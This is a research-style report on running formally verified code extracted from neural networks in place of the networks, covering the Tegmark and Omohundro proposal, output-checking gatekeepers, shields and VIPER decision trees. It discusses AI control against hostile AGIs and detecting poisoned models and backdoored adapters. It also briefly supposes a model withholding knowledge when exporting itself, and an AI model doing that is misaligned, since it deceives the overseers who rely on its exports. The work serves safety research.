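# Running verified code extracted from a neural network in place of the network

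## What it means to run the extracted program

An extracted program is ordinary code that expresses what a trained neural network has learned. Researchers get one by analysing the inside of the network, by imitating its outputs, or by having an AI model write the code. They usually want the program to help them understand the network, which stays in use. Guaranteed safe AI is a research programme that aims at AI systems with mathematical proofs that they meet stated requirements. Some of its advocates would prove that the extracted program meets its requirements, then run it and retire the network, a step this report calls substitution. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue for substitution on the ground that a network is needed only for learning.

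### Training, running and proving

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training sets the weights by repeatedly measuring how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, and running the network means putting each input through the same arithmetic. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) treats training as convergence on a program whose executions approximate a target function. The network is therefore already a program of a sort, but its text consists of thousands or billions of unlabelled numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them what the network will output for an untried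 input.

Formal verification deals with that kind of question. It starts from a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what a program must or must not do. A requirement like "the pump is safe" has to be made precise, for example as "for all sensor readings in these ranges, the output is at most 5." Formally verifying a program means proving, in a way a machine can check, that it meets the specification on every input the specification covers.

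A proof in this sense is a string of symbols in which each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Finding one can be very hard, because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. Checking one only requires confirming that each step follows the rules, which a small program called a proof checker can do. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. People can inspect 300 lines thoroughly, and after that it doesn't matter who or what found the proof. In his 1998 thesis, the computer scientist George Necula used this idea to propose proof-carrying code, in which software comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it meets a stated specification. The receiving computer checks the proof before it runs the code, so its user doesn't have to trust the sender.

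If the possible inputs are few enough, trying all of them is a proof. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) did this for small networks whose weights a language model had written directly from a description of the task. One of the networks performs five operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers, which makes 327,680 possible inputs, and checking them all took 4.5 seconds. Computers round, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order in which the hardware adds the terms, and the paper needed a separate theorem to show that rounding could not change an answer. The theorem does not hold on hardware set to lower-precision arithmetic. The paper also notes that for a rule that stands alone, a program is simpler than a network.

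### Explaining, certifying, replacing

People put extracted programs to three different uses, and a proof about the program is worth something different in each.

The most common use of an extracted program is to explain what the network is doing, while the network itself still runs. Much of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's weights and internal activations to find out which algorithm it computes, has this aim. The program is judged by its fidelity, which *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines as how accurately one model imitates another.

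A program can match a model on every example in a data set and still differ from it on other inputs. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) fitted a short program to a piece of a language model that decides whether a quotation should close with a single or a double mark. The program agreed with the model on every example in the data set. Somani then gave both to a solver, a tool that looks for counterexamples by logic instead of by sampling. It found one with three symbols: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. For this input, the model picks the single mark and the program picks the double one. If the program is used only as an explanation, someone can fix this error. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) goes further, arguing that an explanation must be wrong somewhere, since a completely faithful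 one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary.

The next use of the program is to certify the network, which is still what runs. Engineers prove that the program meets the specification, bound how far the network can differ from the program, and conclude that the network meets the specification too.

Or engineers can replace the network, which is substitution. The program runs and the network does not.

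### An invented example: one pump, two controllers

Everything in this example is made up. A factory cools a chemical tank, and a neural network N reads six sensors and sets the flow of coolant in litres per minute. The hose bursts if the flow goes above 5, so the specification is "output never above 5". Engineers have studied N and written a program P that imitates it:

P(x) = 1.2 + 0.03 × T + 0.6 × L

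Here x stands for all six sensor readings, T is the tank's temperature, from 0 to 100 degrees, and L is how full the tank is, from 0 to 1. P does not use the other four readings.

The proof that P meets the specification takes one line. P is largest when T and L are both at their maximum, and then it equals 1.2 + 3 + 0.6 = 4.8. If the factory runs P, this proof is enough to show that P won't endanger the hose, even if P is a terrible imitation of N.

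Now suppose the factory keeps running N and offers the proof about P as its evidence. N(x) cannot exceed P(x) by more than the distance between them, so

N(x) ≤ P(x) + |N(x) − P(x)| ≤ 4.8 + |N(x) − P(x)|

and the right-hand side stays within 5 only if |N(x) − P(x)| is at most 0.2. This has to hold on every input x. (Strictly, only the inputs where N is above P matter, and N might keep below 5 for reasons that have nothing to do with P. But then the proof about P is not what shows it.)

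The engineers try a million random inputs and find no difference larger than 0.15. If each sensor has 1,000 possible readings, there are 10¹⁸ combinations, and the tests have covered one in a trillion. By the usual statistical rule, a million random draws with no larger difference give 95% confidence that such differences occur in fewer than about three in a million of all combinations. That still leaves room for about three trillion inputs on which N might output a flow of 6. The estimate also holds only for readings that arise the way the test readings did, and a jammed sensor's readings are not random. Testing every combination at the speed of the 4.5-second check by Bhattacharjee and colleagues would take more than 400,000 years.

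### Why the bound is so hard to get

They could try to prove the bound. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, formally define the task for two networks as showing that their outputs differ by less than some number ε on every input in a given set. P can be written as a tiny network, so the definition fits the pump. Deciding whether the bound holds is coNP-complete. A bad input is quick to confirm once found, but every known method for ruling out all bad inputs can, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that checking whether if-then rules extracted from a network hold for it everywhere is also coNP-complete.

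Teuber and colleagues note that comparing two networks is, in this sense, as hard as the standard problem of verifying one. This makes certifying N by way of P much less appealing, because the engineers wrote P when N was too hard to reason about, and proving the bound requires reasoning about all of N.

Typical networks may be easier to verify than the worst case, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes rapid advances in network verification. But the reported size limits are still low. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examined tools that check the code a computer actually executes, including its rounding, and put their upper limit at networks of 64 to 512 neurons. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reviews work that proves properties of a network from an account of its mechanism, and finds that this work is confined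 to small models.

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes full proofs that two implementations of the same language model are equivalent, for models of up to 12 billion parameters. The proof for the largest model took under six minutes. The prover can use the structure that the two implementations share, but a formula like P, with three constants, has no parts that correspond to N's layers.

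In *BlockCert*, Andric (2025) shows that an extracted model can be much closer to the original in tests than a worst-case bound can guarantee. He wrote out each of the 22 blocks of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, in an explicit form that a small interpreter can run. He gave each block a certificate of how far it deviated from the original on a set of prompts. The extracted blocks copied the original weights, so the two versions had only numerical differences. When he ran all the blocks together, the largest deviation on his ten hardest prompts was about 2.1, and the quality of the model's predictions was practically unchanged. The worst-case bound multiplies each block's error by the most that the later blocks could enlarge it. For the five blocks he lists, his upper limits on that factor run from about 160,000 to 600,000 per block, and the resulting bound was many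 orders of magnitude above any deviation he observed. Andric acknowledges that his certificates cover only the prompts he traced. A short program that works differently inside is unlikely to be easier to certify than this copy of the network.

For a specification this crude, the factory should simply clip N's output at 5. The clip is a very simple example of a shield, which is checked code that runs alongside a network and keeps it within limits. *Toward Neural-Network-Guided Program Synthesis and Verification* (2021) describes a fuller version by Zhu and colleagues, who train a network controller, build an ordinary program that imitates it, verify the program, and use it as the shield while the network stays in service. This approach falls between certifying the network and replacing it. It needs no bound on |N(x) − P(x)|, because the guarantee comes from the code that can overrule the network.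 A limit on a single output is easy to enforce, but a requirement such as "the tank never overheats in the next hour" is harder because the shield must predict what each flow would lead to.

### What the factory gives up

Running P in place of N can make the plant work less well. In the pump example, suppose that when the coolant begins to boil, the pressure and vibration sensors give an unusual pair of readings. N's training data contained a few such episodes, and N learned to cut the flow to 2, which saves the pump. None of the million random tests included that combination of readings. P reads neither sensor, so it keeps the flow at 4.5 and the pump is ruined. Both flows meet the specification, which covers the hose but not the pump. The factory loses performance wherever N acted better than P, though it may also benefit from losing N's bad habits. Unknown differences between N and P would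 undermine the safety argument if the factory ran N, but when it runs P, they affect how well the plant works and not whether the hose is safe.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026) give a real example in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. They trained networks to steer five simulated drones on a 20-by-20 grid, with 200 steps to capture three targets without colliding. They then imitated each network's policy, the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next, with a decision tree, a branching set of about 1,800 yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time on held-out data. A model checker, software that computes the probability of an event in a formal model, calculated a 0.3% chance of a collision under the trees, below the permitted 1%.

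They wanted the result to hold for the networks, though, and ran into the same problem as with the pump. Their formal bound adds the 2.1% rate of disagreement once for each of the 200 steps, so it only shows that the networks' collision probability is at most about 420%. They call this bound vacuous and rely on sampling instead. Drones flown by the networks collided in 0.2% of 10,000 simulated episodes, which is good evidence that collisions are rare but not a proof. The low rate makes sense because only 7% of the disagreements between tree and network arose when drones were close to colliding.

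Flying the trees instead of the networks would have removed the need for the bound. Other approximations would still have needed defending, because the formal model estimates the behaviour of neighbouring drones from recorded runs. The drones would also have caught all three targets in time less often, at a rate of 43.8% with the trees compared with 48.2% with the networks.

A four-point gap on a toy grid may be tolerable, but the capability objection is that no manageable program can match the networks people most want to deploy, so substitution loses performance. The competitiveness objection is that developers who deploy only verified code will fall behind those who deploy networks. The third objection, the residual gap, is that things can still go wrong after a correct proof if the specification, the model of the world or an unverified part of the system is wrong.

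## Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for deploying only proven code

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, argue for replacing neural networks with verified code extracted from them as part of a larger plan. Their 2023 paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental work. They assume that some AGIs will be hostile or have hostile owners, and that these AGIs will find any weakness that testing has missed. They therefore call provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" in their title.

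The part of the plan that concerns neural networks has five premises:

1. Neural networks are the best tool there is for discovering algorithms.
2. They owe this to being differentiable, which helps while they learn and not afterwards.
3. A trained network is one parallel computing architecture among others, so verified software that does the same job should cost no performance.
4. A proof about software is hard to find but cheap to check, so an AI that nobody trusts can do the finding.
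5. Against a hostile AGI, only a proof gives people good reason to rely on a system.

Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that people should deploy powerful AI only as proof-carrying code, on hardware that runs nothing else. They also make what they call a controversial claim, that this code will generally not be a neural network, because the insides of language models look far too messy to verify easily.

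### How the premises work

A neural network is differentiable, so an engineer can calculate, for all the weights at once, how a slight change in each would raise or lower the error. Training uses these results to adjust the weights. Python programs can't be improved this way. A program one character away from the right one may not run at all, so a search has to try out candidates, and with an alphabet of 100 characters there are 10²⁰⁰ strings of length 100. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that the black-box network "helps for learning, not for execution".

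Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. In their view, machine learning had overtaken people at discovery for many tasks by 2023. They want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. Writing the code and the proof were the hard parts. People had written and verified seL4, the core of an operating system, but only with "gargantuan effort".

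Tegmark and Omohundro hoped AI would take over the work of finding proofs, partly because a long proof can be split into shorter ones. If the number of candidate proofs doubles with each added symbol, a proof of 40 symbols has about a trillion candidates, while two proofs of 20 symbols have about two million in total. This reduction depends on finding a good halfway point, but programmers tend to build large programs from many small functions, and the proof can be split at the boundaries between them. Checking proofs adds little to the running time, because an operating system can keep a record of which ones it has already checked. People write the proof checker, though AI may write both the code and the proof.

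The last premise rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of a theory has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so Tegmark and Omohundro reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. They are right that every true property of a finite machine has a proof, since the proof could simply list every case. But even the invented pump controller had 10¹⁸ cases, and a true property can have a proof that nobody will ever find or have room to store. So the lack of a *known* proof doesn't imply that an attacker could violate the property, only that the defenders can't rule it out. That is still dangerous if the attacker is much cleverer than they are.

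### Equal performance in a form that a proof can use

The argument for replacing the network with verified code depends most on the premise that the code will perform as well. Tegmark and Omohundro write that if verified software replicates what powerful networks do, "we shouldn't expect to suffer a performance hit".

One reading of this claim is true but useless. A trained network is already a program, so anyone can write out its arithmetic, weights included, in an ordinary programming language and get code with the same outputs at about the same speed. Andric did something close to this with the blocks of TinyLlama. But proving things about that code is just as hard as proving them about the network.

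A useful replacement for the network must match its performance, run about as fast, and be structured so that its properties can be proved. Any two of these are easy to get. The network written out as code performs well and runs fast. The pump formula P runs fast and has a one-line proof. A chess program that searches every continuation to the end of the game plays perfectly, and this is not hard to prove, but it would need longer than the lifetime of the universe to choose its first move. The point about differentiability explains why training finds good algorithms, but it leaves open whether those algorithms have a form that is both fast and provable.

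A counting argument shows that most functions can't be written in any short form. A function that turns 20 yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. Fewer than 2^1,000,000 programs are shorter than a million bits, so fewer than one function in 2^48,576 has a program that is at least 5% shorter than the complete table of answers.

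A network must learn some of the world's regularities to do well on inputs it has not seen. It is not known how much of its skill consists of regularities that fit into compact code, and how much consists of a vast number of small particulars. Christiano (2026), in *Explaining computational phenomena*, presents a formal version of the conjecture that every surprising computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and argues that people or machines may be able to find such explanations efficiently. Batson (2026), in *Interpretability*, compares trained networks to biological systems, "full of idiosyncrasy" and shaped by accidents of how they developed. Both could be right, since each striking thing a network does might have a short explanation even if no short program does everything the network does.

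Length alone does not rule out a proof, though. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to read the code or the proof, so they would accept a long program made of separately provable parts. The program could contain an enormous table of learned facts, as long as the property to prove does not depend on what the facts are. For example, a proof that a translation program never opens a network connection can treat the program's million dictionary entries as arbitrary text.

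The same method also works for a neural network, however. We can prove that the code that multiplies the weights never opens a connection, whatever the weights are, so requirements like this don't need extraction. Extraction is worth the effort when the requirement depends on what the network has learned, as with "never steer into a pedestrian", and then the learned part has to be in a form that the proof can use. For knowledge that is a matter of degree, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest probabilistic programs, which calculate with uncertain quantities, along with proofs that the probability of bad outcomes stays below a stated limit. They list verifying such programs as a challenge still to be met.

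Tegmark and Omohundro's own examples make the performance premise harder to accept. To show that machine learning beats people at discovering algorithms, they cite translation, image generation and chatbots, where networks outperform anything people know how to code. These examples are good evidence that networks learn well, but nobody had equivalent code for any of these tasks.

### The interpolation example

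Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest that proof-carrying code may be more efficient than a network. Their evidence is that networks do worse than older methods at basic tasks such as low-dimensional interpolation, which means estimating a function of a few inputs between points where its value is known.

The result comes from *Precision Machine Learning* (Michaud, Liu and Tegmark, 2022), which compared ReLU networks with an older method, simplex interpolation, mostly on formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. With two inputs, simplex interpolation divides the plane into triangles with known points at the corners and lays a flat surface across each triangle. ReLU networks also produce flat pieces joined at their edges, so a large enough network can express anything that simplex interpolation can. Given the same amount of data and number of parameters, simplex interpolation was more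 accurate for functions of one or two inputs. With more inputs, the networks were often more accurate.

The scaling laws account for the reversal. With N parameters and d inputs, the error of simplex interpolation shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/d). For a formula with six inputs, a tenfold smaller error requires a thousand times as many parameters. The networks often improved as though d were 2, at least at first, and at that rate ten times as many parameters are enough. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to the modular structure of the formulas. The product x₁·x₂·x₃, for example, is two multiplications in a row, each with only two inputs. A network that learns this structure has an easier problem to solve. When they built the structure into the networks by hand, the results were similar but slightly better. They advise practitioners to consider splines, which are smooth curves fitted piece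 by piece, for problems with one or two inputs, and usually networks for problems with more, such as driving or translation, which have far more than two.

Even for one input, the example is not evidence that networks are inefficient to run. Any one-input function made of straight segments is a weighted sum of terms of the form ReLU(x − c), one for each corner, so a network could have matched the interpolation exactly. Michaud and colleagues attribute the whole shortfall to training, which failed to find the right weights. The networks therefore fell short at learning, which Tegmark and Omohundro say networks excel at. A better training procedure brought the errors on one-input problems within two to four orders of magnitude of the limit set by computer rounding.

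*Comparing Machine Learning and Interpolation Methods for Loop-Level Calculations* (2021) did compare speed and file size. It used five million training points and functions of 3, 5, 6 and 9 inputs, some of them from particle physics. With three inputs, the most accurate method was radial basis function interpolation, which adds up smooth bumps centred on known points. With five, six and nine inputs, a network was by far the most accurate. The network was also the fastest at producing new values and had the smallest file. These results count directly against the idea that the older code would be more efficient, at least for functions like these.

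*Precision Machine Learning* contains a better example for Tegmark and Omohundro's case. One of its test functions is x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃. A network with 12 hidden units can in principle compute this almost perfectly, but training left the error at least ten orders of magnitude above the rounding limit, and the improved procedure only reduced it from about 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴. One line of ordinary code gives the right answer up to rounding, takes almost no compute, and is very easy to reason about. The program is better in all these respects because the function was a short formula to begin with, and Michaud and colleagues chose functions of that kind on purpose. Replacing a network with code loses nothing, and can even improve the results, where a short program exists and somebody finds it, but the interpolation example gives no reason to expect one for translation or driving.

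### Two ways to get the program

In the first of Tegmark and Omohundro's two routes, the model that has the knowledge writes the code itself. They compare this with what scientists do. A human brain is as much a black box as a neural network, yet people can write down how objects move under gravity in symbols that others can turn into a program.

They concede that people are the only species that can do this fairly well, so the ability to turn *all* of one's black-box knowledge into code may require intelligence of at least AGI level. In that case, the method would work only after somebody had built AGI, which some researchers think is too late. Their concession does not rule out a weaker model exporting part of what it knows, which may be enough for a pump.

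In the second route, another AI extracts the learned program from the first one's weights. Tegmark and Omohundro call this artificial neuroscience and see mechanistic interpretability as its beginning. The second AI has an advantage over a neuroscientist studying a brain because it can observe every neuron and connection. The first network doesn't need to understand itself or cooperate. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a benchmark in which a network is trained on pairs of unsorted and sorted lists, and interpretability tools must recover the sorting algorithm it learned.

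Mayer (2023) raised an early objection to this route in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, a response to a TED talk in which Tegmark described the same pairing of a learner with a neuroscientist. Mayer thought the plan possible in principle but pointed out that people could extract only very simple algorithms, and that interpretability lagged far behind what models could do. He also saw a danger in success, because anyone who could put the algorithms of advanced AI into readable form could use them to build more advanced AI.

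By November 2026 there was some evidence on how well one AI can read another's weights. Researchers at MIT had reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, could look at the raw weights of a small network and name the game it had learned to play. Two papers examined how much models actually read the weights in such tasks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a network's shape can reveal a lot about its purpose. If a network takes images of 32 by 32 pixels and has ten outputs, it was probably built for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, and a language model can guess this without reading any weights. The paper concludes that models also recover some real structure from the weights.

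*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 identified the game almost perfectly, but did no better than chance once the experimenters shuffled the weights. Shuffling doesn't change a network's shape, so the models must have used the weights. They mostly used the input layer, which shows which parts of the screen a network responds to. In all 10 runs, Astra also picked out a small language model poisoned during training, and it spotted 23 of 32 malicious adapters, which are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour. But it never found the trigger for the bad behaviour or described the behaviour itself, and an extracted program would have to contain that kind of detail.

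The same paper reports one case of full extraction, in which two models independently turned a network that plays the video game Breakout into Python code. The code chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But Astra had written that network's weights directly, and *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* describes such networks as behaving like compiled programs. The two models therefore recovered a program that was already in the network, and a network that got its weights from training might not contain one.

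### The extractable fraction

The idea of extracting knowledge from a network without deploying it predates the 2023 paper. evhub (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, described "microscope AI", in which researchers study a trained model to learn what it has learned and then act on that knowledge themselves. The post is the AI researcher Evan Hubinger's interpretation of the views of Olah, an interpretability researcher. Tegmark wants the knowledge to end up in verified code, which nobody has to understand, rather than in people's heads.

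In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk of a few minutes, Tegmark (2025) gave a reason for hope about the point conceded in 2023. He said that "cats can't code", while people can put a modest fraction of what they know into Python. He conjectured that the extractable fraction of a network's knowledge grows with its intelligence, so that systems close to superintelligence would be very good at analysing their own knowledge and exporting it as provably safe code. If so, the most powerful networks would be the easiest to replace with verified code.

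Comparing cats and people gives only two data points, and the two species differ in more than intelligence. People have language, schools and centuries of written mathematics, and someone who codes up the motion of a falling ball is mostly using Newton's work. It is also unclear whether the fraction of knowledge that can be spelled out grows within our own species. An expert chess player knows far more than a beginner, but part of that extra knowledge is a feel for positions that the expert can't explain.

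Tegmark gave another example in the same talk. If the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worked out a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, nobody would put him on board to steer. They would ask him to code the algorithm, and then they would verify it. This is persuasive for rockets, where the knowledge is in equations from the start. But if Bengio were unusually good at telling from a friend's voice that something was wrong, he could put little of that skill into code. Much of what people value in language models seems closer to this skill than to rocket guidance.

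Even if the conjecture is true, the fraction of a network's knowledge that can be exported as code could grow while the amount left behind also grows. Suppose one network contains 100 units of knowledge, half of which can be exported, and its successor contains 1,000, of which 80% can be exported. The successor's program would contain 800 units, far more than the whole older network, but the knowledge left behind would have grown from 50 units to 200. So verified code could soon outdo every past network and still fall further behind the best current one. A company whose rivals deploy the best networks could not ignore that gap, though a factory that only needs its pump to work could.

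Nobody can count what a network knows, but task scores can stand in for a count. Researchers could score a model on performing a task directly, have it write a program for the same task, run the program without the model, and divide the program's score by the model's. Repeating this with each generation of models would show whether the ratio rises. Researchers would also need to record whether anyone can prove anything useful about the programs, because a model could raise the ratio by writing ever longer and messier code.

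The hard part is making sure that the knowledge in the program came from the network. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, distinguishes two ways knowledge gets into code. *Encoding* turns something already written down, such as a formula from a physics textbook, into executable code. *Learning by execution* means running code to find something out and keeping the answer. For example, one coding agent created a channel in a messaging app, looked at the response, and wrote a parser to fit it. In a corpus of 29,260 records of agents at work, Monperrus found that one in four lines of code served to find something out in this way.

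Tegmark's conjecture matters most for knowledge that a network picked up in training and that nobody had written down. A model that writes out quicksort is reproducing a textbook algorithm. If an agent writes a good game controller after fifty test runs, it may have learned most of what the controller contains from those runs rather than in training. A fair test of the conjecture would therefore need to use tasks that no textbook covers and forbid trial runs.

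Mehta, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to such a test in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*. They had language-model agents build small networks by programming the weights and features in code, without gradient-based training. The agents produced compact, accurate networks for arithmetic and for sentiment classification (judging whether a text is positive or negative). Textbooks explain arithmetic, but judging sentiment is closer to a skill that people have without being able to state it, so the sentiment result is some evidence that a model can put such a skill into readable form. However, the agents also learned from their earlier attempts, and the experiment doesn't separate what they learned that way from what they knew at the start.

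*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* compares generations of models and finds that they could write a good game-playing policy as Python roughly one generation before they could write it as network weights. Code therefore seems to be the easier medium for a language model, which is encouraging for the first route. The result doesn't show that models can export a growing share of their own knowledge, since a model can know a lot about Breakout from reading. Vericoding success rates, which ranged from 27% to 82% depending on the programming language in Tegmark's 2025 talk, don't show this either. They measure how often an AI can write proven code for a specification someone has supplied, and a model could be excellent at that while unable to put its own skills into code.

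A low ratio would also be ambiguous, because the model might be unable to export its knowledge or might be withholding some of it. A proof can show that the exported program meets its specification, but not that the program includes everything the model has learned.

In *Neural network interpretability*, a lecture given on 1 September, Tegmark (2026) treats the idea as a goal not yet reached. The abstract describes "the ultimate interpretability challenge" as enabling AI systems to "self-export" their algorithms and knowledge into formally verified code, as people can export what their brains have learned. Here the network does the exporting, whereas in 2023 interpretability meant a second AI reading the first one's weights. The first route has therefore become the aim of interpretability research, which was meant to supply the second.

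### Checking the outputs and keeping the network

The 2023 paper mentions another way to combine an untrusted network with proofs: requiring an inscrutable AI to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. The network keeps running, and a checker verifies each proof before the action is taken.

This is closer to the main design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote with 15 others. The design has three components: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification; and a verifier that produces a guarantee. It does not depend on how the AI was made. If the verifier can establish that the AI, or just its output, satisfies the specification, the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the AI. The paper also discusses replacing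 networks with verified software, for whole systems or their key modules, but as "a complementary approach."

The two designs call for different proofs. Write S(x, y) for the claim that output y is safe in situation x. Before anyone runs an extracted program P, somebody has to prove

S(x, P(x)) for every x

and afterwards no further proof is necessary. With an output checker, the network N receives one particular x and proposes one particular y, and the proof only has to establish S(x, y) for that pair. The next situation needs a new proof. In exchange, N can be as large and as messy as it likes, because the proof is not about N.

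The checker also avoids much of the performance loss. In the pump example, a checker that enforces the limit of 5 would let N cut the flow when the coolant boils, an ability the factory lost by switching to P. But if N proposes a good action and can't prove it safe, the checker must reject it, and the factory needs a default action. If the requirement is that the tank never overheats in the next hour, N has to supply a plan for the hour and a proof that the plan is safe, based on a model of how the tank heats up.

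Both designs inherit the errors of that world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand and 200 steps, this lower bound is about 82%.

Omohundro has since advocated checking outputs. He accepts that directly verifying networks as complex as transformers, the type behind today's language models, is unlikely to be practical, and he describes the 2023 and 2024 papers as about "gatekeepers" between such systems and the actions they take. In one of his examples, a machine synthesises DNA. Experts on a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper would let the machine make only those. No one would have to know how the AI that ordered a sequence had come up with it. Tegmark's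 talks of 2025 and 2026 develop the other half of the joint paper, in which the network itself is not deployed.

Whether it is better to check a network's outputs or replace the network with proven code depends partly on how much time there is. A DNA order can wait while an AI searches for a proof, and checking the output keeps the AI's full ability available. Proven code has the advantage for a drone that needs a new command every few milliseconds, because the proof is finished before take-off. Output checking also leaves a powerful network running with the gatekeeper as the only safeguard, and the proof doesn't cover anything the network can affect without passing the gatekeeper.

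## Decision trees extracted from game-playing and control networks

Five years before Tegmark and Omohundro published their plan, three MIT researchers replaced neural networks with decision trees on a few small games and control problems. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) started with networks that could play two versions of Pong and balance a pole on a moving cart. They turned each network's policy into a tree, proved properties of the tree, and ran it in place of the network. The tree scored as well as the network on all three tasks.

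The networks had learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for good results. VIPER, the algorithm that extracts the trees, uses only a network's actions and its estimates of how much better they are than the alternatives. It does not use the network's weights.

### How VIPER fits a tree

A decision tree for Pong might test whether the ball's horizontal position is below 12, and every path through the tree ends at a leaf that names an action. Standard software can fit such a tree to a table of states and actions recorded while the network plays. A tree fitted only to this recording will eventually make a small mistake and reach a state that the network would never have reached, and the recording has no example of what to do there. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into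 Programs*, found that this kind of copying did worse than methods that collect examples from the tree's own play.

VIPER is one of those methods. It works as follows:

1. Train a network to do the task.
2. Let the network play, and record each state along with the action it chose.
3. Give each recorded state a weight for how much a wrong action there could cost.
4. Draw a sample of the records in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it.
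5. Let the tree play, and record the states it reaches. Label each one with the action the network would have chosen, and add these records to the others.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, and keep the tree that does best in validation.

For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds and collected ten games in each. The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a

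Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the player takes action a now and the network makes every later decision. V(s) is the expected total if the network makes this decision too. The weight is therefore the largest loss of expected reward that a single wrong action could cause.

Here is an invented example. While the ball is far away, moving up, staying and moving down lead to expected rewards of 20, 19.9 and 19.8. The weight is 20 − 19.8 = 0.2, because there is plenty of time to correct a mistake. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the same actions lead to 20, 12 and 10, so the weight is 10. Suppose the recording has 98 states of the first kind and 2 of the second. A tree that gets only the two urgent states wrong agrees with the network 98% of the time, and its errors have a total weight of 20. A tree that gets ten of the easy states wrong agrees only 90% of the time, but its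 errors weigh 2. Weighted sampling makes the urgent states about half of the data instead of 2%, so the fitting software works hardest on the states that decide the game. (The weight assumes the worst possible mistake, so it exaggerates a little if the tree would have stayed put, which costs 8.)

Bastani and colleagues prove that agreement with the network, or fidelity, can be a poor guide to choosing its replacement. They describe a corridor in which the best policy walks left and turns off just before the end to collect the full reward. A policy that always walks left agrees with the best one everywhere except at the turn but earns nothing. One that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but collects nearly the full reward at the other end. Fidelity still matters a great deal when a program has to explain or certify a network.

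The weighting also made the trees much smaller. The smallest VIPER tree with a perfect score on Atari Pong had 769 nodes (questions and leaves), compared with 7,967 for the same procedure without weights. Bastani and colleagues also prove a bound on how much less reward a weighted student can earn than its teacher. The bound doesn't apply to decision trees, because it requires a kind of loss function that trees don't have, so the evidence for the trees' scores comes from test games.

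For toy Pong and cart-pole balancing, the networks output only a probability for each action, and VIPER used the logarithms of these probabilities in place of Q. The weights then reflect how much more probability the network assigns to its chosen action than to the alternatives, which may not match how much a mistake would reduce the total reward.

### Why solvers can handle trees

Each test in the tree compares one variable with a threshold, so the states that reach a given leaf form a box in which the tree always takes the same action. If the ball and paddle move in straight lines between bounces, the next state is a linear function of the current one within each region. The claim "there is a start from which the tree loses" then becomes a long formula of linear inequalities joined by *and* and *or*. A solver such as Z3, which Bastani and colleagues used, either finds values that satisfy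 the formula and describe a losing game, or proves that none exist.

A ReLU network is also made of linear pieces, but there can be too many to check one by one. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, while a network with 50 ReLU units has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of units switched on and off, about a quadrillion. Trees also produce too many cases to check individually when a proof covers many time steps. If any of 16 leaves could apply at each of 40 steps, there would be 16⁴⁰ possible sequences. Most of them can't happen, and a solver can discard many at once, but the number of steps still limits what anyone can prove.

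### The Pong and cart-pole proofs

The toy version of Pong has a wall in place of the opponent, and five numbers describe its state: the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions, and the paddle's position. The specification is that the ball never gets past the paddle. Because a game can go on forever, Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, which is long enough for the slowest ball they allowed to cross the screen twice. Applying this result repeatedly covers a game of any length.

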